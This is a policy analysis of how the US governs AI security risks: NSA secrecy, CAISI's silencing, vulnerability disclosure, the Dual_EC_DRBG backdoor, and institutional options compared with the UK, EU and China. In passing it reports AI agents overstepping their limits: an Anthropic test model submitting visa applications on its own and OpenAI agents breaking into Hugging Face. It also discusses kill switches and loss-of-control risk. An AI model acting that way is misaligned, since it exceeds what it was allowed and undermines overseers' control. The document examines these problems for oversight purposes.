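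A promise to stay within the law also protects Americans less than it may seem to. US agencies have bought commercial data about people, including their phones' locations, without a warrant. In the past, agencies lacked the staff to read everything they could lawfully collect. An AI model could read it all and produce a file on each person, which could turn this practice into mass surveillance without any change in the law. Congress could prevent this by requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying such data or searching Americans' messages. The limits on surveillance would then depend much less on a company's terms of service.

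## Secrecy, conflicting missions and oversight

A warrant requirement protects people only if someone outside the agency can find out whether officials obey it. Outside scrutiny is also needed when the NSA decides which AI models are dangerous, but the agency works in secret. It also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to use the models it judges. Even if it stopped hacking, it could still apply a secret threshold badly, and publishing its criteria would not stop it from bending them to suit its own hackers.

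### A threshold that outsiders cannot see

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, set out the main objections in Tech Policy Press. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and gives the public no way to get the benchmark or its results through a freedom of information request. Courts and journalists can eventually check how officials approved a drug or set a car safety rule, but a researcher couldn't tell whether the NSA had treated two similar models alike.

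The order's text in the Federal Register supports her in that it doesn't mention oversight, but it doesn't forbid oversight either. Congress's intelligence committees can demand a briefing, and the GAO can ask to audit the programme, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits.

A secret threshold is also hard to correct because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, no outside expert is there to catch a mistake. Developers would have a reason to complain if the NSA set the threshold too low and labeled ordinary models dangerous. But if it set the threshold too high, the developer of a dangerous model that escaped the label would have no reason to complain, and nobody else would know enough to object.

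Officials have good reason to hide the benchmark's tasks, since attackers could use them to learn which exploits the government can't detect. They have much less reason to hide how many models the NSA has assessed, how many it has labelled, or how often another agency disagreed.

### How CAISI stopped publishing

Until June 2026, the public could read about some of the same capabilities in CAISI's reports. Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, describes the dispute behind this. Some officials thought the order set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI pressed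 the administration to preserve the centre's power. CAISI kept testing, but the White House had it take down an announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The public lost a comparison of leading models by evaluators with no product to sell, and now learns about CAISI's work mostly from companies. Anthropic reported the centre's praise for Fable 5's safeguards, but companies have less reason to report bad results. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or it may have found some that were never made public.

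A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort." That doesn't explain why the reports had to stop. The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order, and they finished the order's testing framework by early August.

In November the centre was still publishing nothing and had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the tech industry. Defenders say that being closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both would help a centre whose advice nobody has to follow, but they would not give hospitals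 access to its unpublished results.

The rules against altering findings also became weaker. In August the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, revised its scientific integrity policy. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complains that the new version omits independent review and drops commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration. Another letter to the department (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists NIST, which houses the centre, among the bodies whose neutrality is at risk. Both letters are mainly about the census and economic statistics, and there is no public evidence that anyone has altered an AI assessment. But the White House silenced a civilian unit without moving it into a security agency, so civilian control does not guarantee openness.

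A legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee public access either. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office must post its annual reports online, but in 2026 it put them behind a login that requires a Defense Department access card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives the official reason that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for new reports but weaker for those that had been public for years, since foreign intelligence services have presumably kept copies. Hegseth had already cut the office's staff by about 74%, which made the explanation harder for critics to believe.

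### The December 2026 cryptography statement

On 2 December 2026 the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but did not name the affected systems. They had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers points out that their statement gives banks no timetable or technical requirements.

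In separate advice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told agencies with national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. It also told them to isolate and monitor anything they couldn't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*. The two assessments can both be true, but they don't make clear how long there is to act.

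Secrecy is easier to defend here than in the case of CAISI's reports. If millions of computers use a weak system, naming it before anyone can replace it would help attackers. Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data* reported that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal", but couldn't give details. A hospital that wasn't briefed has to rely on his word and the NSA's when deciding how much to spend. The agencies could have made that decision easier by giving a deadline for naming the affected systems.

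The hospital also has to trust advice on encryption from an agency whose job includes breaking it.

### How the NSA decides whether to reveal a flaw

The NSA uses undisclosed software flaws to spy on foreign governments and terrorists. An AI model that finds such flaws therefore threatens American networks and helps the NSA break into foreign ones. NSA officials were impressed by how well Anthropic's model found flaws, according to *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

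This conflict could bias the agency's judgment. It might exaggerate a model's danger to get early use of the model, or to stop others from finding flaws that the agency is exploiting. Or it might keep quiet about a flaw that a model revealed during testing. There is no public evidence that it has done any of this. But Executive Order 14409 also gives the NSA a consulting role in the clearinghouse for software flaws, and nothing in the order stops the agency from exploiting what it learns there.

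Since 2010 the United States has had a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps in the original charter:

1. The agency that finds a flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends revealing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to explain how disclosure would affect their work.
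3. If they disagree, a review board votes. Its members include agencies that mostly attack, such as the CIA, and others that mostly defend, such as the Department of Homeland Security.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to reveal the flaw. Otherwise the board reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign states are exploiting it.

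A revised 2017 charter put the National Security Council in charge and favoured disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But agencies can exempt flaws they buy under a confidentiality agreement or get from a foreign partner. The process is mostly policy rather than law, so a president can change it.

Officials have claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The only public figures come from the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, including 10 that the board had earlier decided to keep. The page doesn't give the number still withheld. The board would have kept about 3 of that year's new flaws if the other 29 disclosures were 90% of them, or 29 if they were half. The office admitted that it doesn't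 know how many of the 39 were repaired, although the law requires it to report this.

Agencies don't always follow the procedure. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and did so internally. But Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the agency's hackers sometimes wanted a flaw repaired because they considered it too dangerous to keep. In January 2020 the NSA publicly reported a serious Windows flaw that it could have used for spying.

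AI makes keeping a flaw secret riskier, because someone else is more likely to find it. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND estimated the chance of public discovery at 5.7% a year, which gives 16% over three years. If AI raised the yearly chance to a hypothetical 40%, the three-year chance would be 78%. The American vulnerability database recorded 45,207 flaws by late July 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, so the yearly chance has probably risen. That strengthens the case for disclosure, and an agency that knows of many flaws also loses less by disclosing one. But a procedure that disclosed 39 flaws in a year may not cope with hundreds at once.

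### WannaCry and Dual_EC_DRBG

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's health service trusts. It spread using EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows. Hackers had stolen the exploit and published it. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack.

The NSA had reportedly used the exploit for more than five years before warning Microsoft, which released a repair two months before WannaCry. An earlier warning would have given hospitals years to install the repair instead of two months, and the stolen exploit would have been much less useful. The agency's defenders can say that it would not have saved careless organisations, since many victims hadn't installed the repair when it was available. Once the NSA had lost control of the exploit, it had no way to make Microsoft's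 customers safe.

The Dual_EC_DRBG case is worse because the NSA appears to have weakened a public standard on purpose. In 2006 NIST published several approved methods for generating random numbers. Computers use these numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and relies on two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s and gets its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP.

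Normally nobody can calculate one from the other. But suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to eQ and kept the number e. Then

e(sQ) = sP

Someone who knows e can multiply the point behind one output by e to get the next secret number, then predict everything the generator produces afterwards. The generator removes 16 bits from each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

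Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007, though they couldn't show that anyone knew e. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on Edward Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately introduced a weakness into the standard. NIST told people to stop using the standard and later withdrew it.

By then others had exploited Dual_EC_DRBG. The network equipment company Juniper disclosed in 2015 that someone had tampered with its firewalls, which used the algorithm. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q with their own point, which would have let them decrypt the traffic.

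NIST, a civilian agency, published the standard after consulting the NSA. In 2014 its outside advisers told it to hire more cryptographers and feel free to reject the NSA's advice. Testers at CAISI would likewise need enough expertise to question any secret task the NSA gave them.

The NSA has also strengthened standards. In the 1970s it helped design an encryption standard called DES, and outsiders suspected sabotage. Around 1990 they learned that the design resisted a method of attack that the public hadn't known about. (The NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by brute force.)

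There is more reason to trust the post-quantum standards that the NSA recommended in December 2026, because NIST chose them through an open competition in which cryptographers around the world attacked the candidates and broke several. The scrutiny continues. CBS News reported that Anthropic announced a theoretical quantum attack on post-quantum encryption two days before the December statement. A bank can therefore follow the NSA's advice without taking the agency's word that the mathematics is sound.

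### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress has separated conflicting missions before. In 1954 it gave the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, the job of both promoting private nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the commission's own experts, thought it was playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling would work in an accident. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research, promotion and weapons work to another agency.

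The precedent fits the Commerce Department at least as well as the NSA, since Commerce both promotes American AI abroad and houses the unit that tests it. The NSA has no particular reason to care how well AI models sell, but it does have a reason to want their abilities for its own use.

Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission removed the conflict but did not make the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, competent. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, a presidential inquiry severely criticised the regulator. In 2013 a panel that President Obama had appointed recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. Obama did not do this, and in 2016 the NSA combined its attackers and defenders more closely because each could learn from the other. A split would sacrifice some of that real advantage.

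### Remedies and their record

| Remedy | Does it help with secrecy? | Does it help with conflicting missions? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared congressional committees | Partly, since members learn secrets but can't repeat them | Yes, if Congress acts on what they learn |
| Inspectors general | Partly | Yes, by checking past decisions |
| Privacy oversight board | Yes, when it can publish | Only where privacy is at stake |
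| Judicial commissioners | Partly | Yes, if they must approve a decision |
| Public summaries | Yes | A little |
| Delayed publication | Yes, eventually | A little, by exposing self-serving choices |
| Cleared outside experts | Partly | Only if the agency doesn't control them |

Members of the congressional intelligence committees can know that an official is misleading the public and be unable to correct him. In March 2013 Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false, but the public didn't find out until Snowden revealed it three months later. Wyden's office told Zero Day that even the classified reports on software flaws don't give the committees enough information to oversee the process. Committees can also become too friendly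 to the programs they oversee. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had unusual access and power, but it promoted nuclear energy so enthusiastically that Congress abolished it in 1977.

Inspectors general work inside an agency and report to both its head and Congress. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. A similar review of files could show whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, whose authority covers the NSA. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

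The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had the access and independence to judge secret programmes, and its reports after Snowden's disclosures influenced Congress. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. Even a full board would be a poor fit for AI testing, because its legal mandate covers counter-terrorism, not foreign hackers or dangerous models.

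Britain has judges check some secret decisions before they take effect. Since 2018 a minister's warrant for interception or hacking has normally needed approval from a judicial commissioner, who can call on technical advisers. The commissioners also inspect how GCHQ decides which software flaws to keep secret. But they depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 it emerged that MI5 had mishandled intercepted data for years while assuring the judges that its safeguards were adequate. A commissioner could also review an order against an AI model, but would need somebody to test the model independently.

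Cleared outside experts could do that testing, for example at the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors. Those centres would be good at catching honest mistakes, but they depend on contracts from the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, which would make it harder for them to accuse the NSA of favouring its own hackers. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for the assessments through the GAO.

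Public summaries need specific requirements. Without them an agency can publish very little, as the one-page report on software flaws shows. A useful annual summary of the NSA's AI work would give the number of models the agency assessed, labelled and declined to label. It would also include the number of software flaws the agency found in testing, how many were repaired and how many it kept. Congress could require the agency to publish old versions of the benchmark two years after replacing them. A judge could approve a longer delay for any task that would still help an attacker.

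## Who should lead: the institutional options compared

Audits and public summaries can expose bad decisions about AI models, but someone still has to make those decisions. Governments have tried or considered four main arrangements. In the United States, an intelligence chief coordinates AI policy. In Britain, a civilian body tests models with help from the security agencies, and researchers at a Washington think tank have proposed a similar arrangement for the United States. In the European Union, a civilian regulator enforces a published law. In China, the Communist Party controls the regulators, the security ministries and the courts.

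### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026) names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal staff. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members.

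Clayton is the only one of the four leaders who works in intelligence. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The venture capital firm published Marc Andreessen's argument for relying on existing criminal law.

Trump told the force to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI, and to handle the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. It is therefore supposed to promote the technology as well as manage its dangers. The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, or 1 February if the 120 days are counted from Trump's announcement. The report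 is to cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

Stan reports that the force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, not an attacker. In the same week, the force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. They also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

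On 3 December officials from the force met six companies that had signed the White House accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors and to announce by the end of the year how they would stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

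### Whether a coordinator can regulate

Clayton gained no legal power over AI companies when he took charge of the force, because a president can't grant that power just by appointing someone to a task force. Congress created his intelligence post in 2004 and let its holder set priorities and budgets for the intelligence agencies, but not fine a company or order a product off the market. The day after the announcement, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

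Other members do have powers over companies. The FTC can sue companies that deceive customers. If a developer advertised that outside auditors checked its models and then didn't hire any, the FTC could plausibly call that deception, even though signing the accord was voluntary. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can get an order and seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Hegseth can exclude a supplier from Pentagon work, as he did with Anthropic. Clayton can't order the FTC or Hegseth to act, but he can bring them a case and ask the president to support him. According to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), the force is focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, so this kind of influence seems to be the plan.

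The accord resembles the rules Clayton enforced as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of its board. Listed American companies have similar checks on their accounts. After the Enron scandal, Congress also required executives to certify those accounts, made it a crime punishable by prison to knowingly certify false ones, and created a body to inspect the auditors. The accord includes neither personal certification backed by prison nor a body to inspect the auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which Trump called "self-policing".

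Clayton has said he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, as financial regulators worked out risk models with banks. Dialogue can help officials who are still learning how a technology works. But banks talk to the Federal Reserve knowing that it can punish them if the talks fail, while an AI company can leave the accord without breaking any law.

Michael, the Pentagon official, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could provide the single place to report incidents that is now missing. But Anthropic would also be reporting its models' weaknesses to a senior official of the department that blacklisted it and that includes the NSA's hackers. Companies would have more reason to be frank if a civilian agency received the reports and the law limited what others could do with them.

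A body that makes no formal decisions is hard to challenge in court, because American courts generally review only an agency's final actions. A developer sued by the FTC could defend itself in court, but if Clayton phoned and asked it to delay a model, a judge might have nothing to review. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The lack of authorisation also means that the next president could abolish the force without anyone's approval.

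### A civilian lead with security support

In November 2025, Egan and Michaels, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed making CAISI the government's lead agency for AI risks. CAISI would bring the NSA and other agencies together instead of waiting for them to consult it. It already has testers, agreements with developers and ways to use classified information, so the government would not have to start from nothing.

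CAISI's main difficulty as the lead agency would be its low rank. It is a small unit inside an agency of the Commerce Department, while the NSA is a vast organisation led by a senior military officer. If they disagreed, the NSA could send junior staff to CAISI's meetings and take its case to the White House. In June 2026, White House officials stopped CAISI from publishing, which shows how little protection it has. A civilian lead would need a law or strong presidential support, and presidential support could end suddenly.

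The United States has divided such work by function before. In 2016 President Obama issued a directive on serious cyberattacks that put the FBI in charge of pursuing attackers, the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Clayton now heads, in charge of intelligence support. Nobody had to decide whether cyberattacks were a police or an intelligence matter. A similar directive for AI could put CAISI in charge of testing and leave the pursuit of attackers to the FBI and the NSA.

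Britain comes closest to this arrangement. UK AISI tests models, MI5's new centre assesses threats and ministers decide how to respond. Ministers answer to Parliament, where opponents can question them in public. But UK AISI has no statute of its own, and ministers have no specific power to stop a developer from releasing a model. The closest British law is probably the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block the sale of a sensitive AI company but doesn't cover what the company does with its products. A developer can therefore refuse a government request, so it has little to appeal against.

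### A civilian regulator

The European Commission makes binding decisions about general-purpose models, and its AI Office does the supervising. Under the AI Act, a public law, the Commission can demand documents, test a model and order a recall. Developers also have clearer rights than under any of the other arrangements. Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

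The AI Act also covers dangers that involve no attacker. Under its code of practice, developers of the most capable models are to assess the risk of losing control of a model, as well as the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must report a serious incident whether a terrorist or a badly configured test caused it.

The regulator's main weakness is that it lacks secret information. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states and let a government withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. So a French intelligence agency could build a hacking tool without the AI Office's approval, and it would not have to tell the AI Office if it learned that a terrorist group was exploiting a particular model.

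France might well choose to share what it knows with the Commission. Member states have seats on a board that advises the Commission, and independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. But officials in 27 countries would have to decide how much to share, and each might worry about leaks from the others.

### State control

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, leads on AI services for the public. In 2023 it issued rules with six other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The rules require a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, and a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work.

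The case of Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, shows how these bodies work together. Didi sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021. The internet regulator opened a security review on 2 July and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app on 4 July. Later that month, officials from seven bodies, including both security ministries, moved into the company's offices. In July 2022 the regulator fined Didi about $1.2 billion.

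The Chinese regulator was in charge throughout, but it could bring in the police and the intelligence services within weeks. No Western arrangement combines a regulator's powers over companies with such easy access to the security services. The drawback is that a company can hardly resist. Chinese law allows appeals against administrative decisions, but judges answer to the same party as the officials they would have to overrule.

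State control can also be strict without targeting the dangers that worry other countries. China's rules focus heavily on political speech, and a chatbot that criticises the party may cause its developer more trouble than one that explains how to attack a foreign power station. The 2023 rules cover only models offered to the public in mainland China, so they could miss a dangerous model made for research or for use abroad.

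### Five tests

The table compares the arrangements as they stand, except that the second column also includes the CNAS proposal. Entries marked with an asterisk are judgements. The others follow fairly directly from the law or a recorded case.

| Test | Intelligence chief coordinates (US) | Civilian lead with security support (UK, CNAS proposal) | Civilian regulator (EU) | State control (China) |
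|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secret threat knowledge | Good | Fair* | Poor | Good* |
| Speed in an emergency | Good* | Fair* | Poor* | Good |
| Reach over attackers abroad | Fair* | Fair* | Poor* | Fair* |
| Coverage of accidents as well as misuse | Fair* | Good* | Good | Fair* |
| Accountability | Poor* | Fair* | Good | Poor |

Clayton ranks highest on secret knowledge because American law gives him access to intelligence from every federal agency. A civilian lead whose staff have clearances can get much of the same information, but agencies may withhold their most sensitive reports. They would probably withhold less if the president ordered them to share.

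The American mark for speed is based mostly on the Fable order, which came about a day after Amazon's warning. The Commerce Department issued the order under export law, so a civilian body with a suitable emergency power can act as fast as a security agency. Britain gets a lower mark because ministers can only ask. The European Commission's mark is a guess based on the steps it has to follow, because it has been able to enforce its rules for only a few months.

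Which agency leads makes little difference to whether a government can reach attackers abroad. The NSA can break into a foreign hacker's server whether an intelligence chief or a commerce official chairs the meetings in Washington. GCHQ can do the same while UK AISI stays in a science ministry, though neither agency can easily arrest the hacker. The EU scores lower because its regulator has no foreign intelligence service of its own, and the member states' services work separately.

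The American mark for accidents is a compromise between conflicting evidence. The force spent its first week on a misbehaving model, which is encouraging. But the government's only formal threshold for dangerous models is based on hacking ability, and intelligence agencies are organised to deal with adversaries. UK AISI tests for a wider range of dangers and publishes its findings, including how models behave when nobody is attacking.

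The marks for accountability depend on whether a developer or an ordinary citizen can learn the rules, see the reasons for a decision and challenge it. The United States scores poorly because it has kept its testing framework private. The title of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, suggests that smaller AI companies resented this. American courts and newspapers are still far freer than Chinese ones, so "poor" describes a much milder problem in the first column than in the last.

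Adding up the marks would be misleading, because the rows differ in importance and some weaknesses are easier to fix than others. A government can give a civilian body access to secret knowledge by issuing clearances and ordering agencies to share, and can let it act quickly by passing an emergency power. Making an intelligence agency explain itself in public is much harder, because the agency often has good reasons for secrecy. This favours a civilian lead with security support, provided the government supplies the clearances and the power. Without them, others may ignore the civilian lead, and an intelligence chief whom the president listens to might protect people better.

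### What national security practitioners think

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, gives some idea of how people in the field see the problem. It collected answers from 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

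| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats | 72% |
| Named speed of response as a major gap in defences | 59% |
| Named legal and regulatory frameworks as a major gap | 48% |
| Rated testing and evaluation effective against catastrophic risks | 74% |
| Median estimate of the chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | 33% |
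| Cybersecurity group only (42 people): favoured some regulatory standard | 93% |

The published findings do not cover who should lead, so they don't support either side's preferred agency. But the respondents evidently think regulation is of some use against determined actors. They put misuse at the top of their list and still rated testing, which developers and governments do to models rather than to attackers, as the most effective protection. Many also complained that the government couldn't check AI systems independently and had to trust what companies told it.

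The two biggest gaps are slow responses and weak legal frameworks. Slow responses are a reason to choose a lead that can act quickly, which may favour a security agency, but weak legal frameworks are a reason for Congress to pass a law.

The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks and asked some to suggest others, so the officials were not a random sample, and people already worried about AI were probably more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, supported the project. Only 21% of those with government experience had served in the intelligence community. The 93% figure represents 39 people, who disagreed about the kind of standard they wanted: 36% of the group preferred federal minimum rules combined with rules for each industry, while 26% preferred compulsory federal requirements across all industries.

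### Proposals to repair the American arrangement

The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside checks on the NSA's assessments, modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP, outside assessors check a service, and officials then decide whether to authorise it. Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the federation suggests using centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University.

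This would help catch technical mistakes, though it would use part of the 30 days the government has with each model. It would not give developers a way to appeal, and the Defense Department would choose the people who check its own agency. The federation's other proposal, to have NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA, would be easier to carry out. A water company refused early access could then point to the criterion it met.

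Other proposals would create legal duties. The force's charter reportedly calls for it to examine whether AI companies should have to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. The accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies that signed it would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring what they have already promised, but Trump may oppose one because he has ruled out federal AI regulation.

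In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that released such a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department is a civilian body, but it also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already employs many scientists who are used to handling secrets.

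The bill requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. It would therefore give the government reliable access to new models, which the voluntary agreements do not, but no clear power to stop a dangerous one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some members of Congress called for a stronger measure, a sort of government-held "kill-switch", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would instead leave the companies in control of the switch.

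A government switch would need the protections that the Fable order lacked, whichever agency controlled it. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Clayton's report is due about six weeks after that date.
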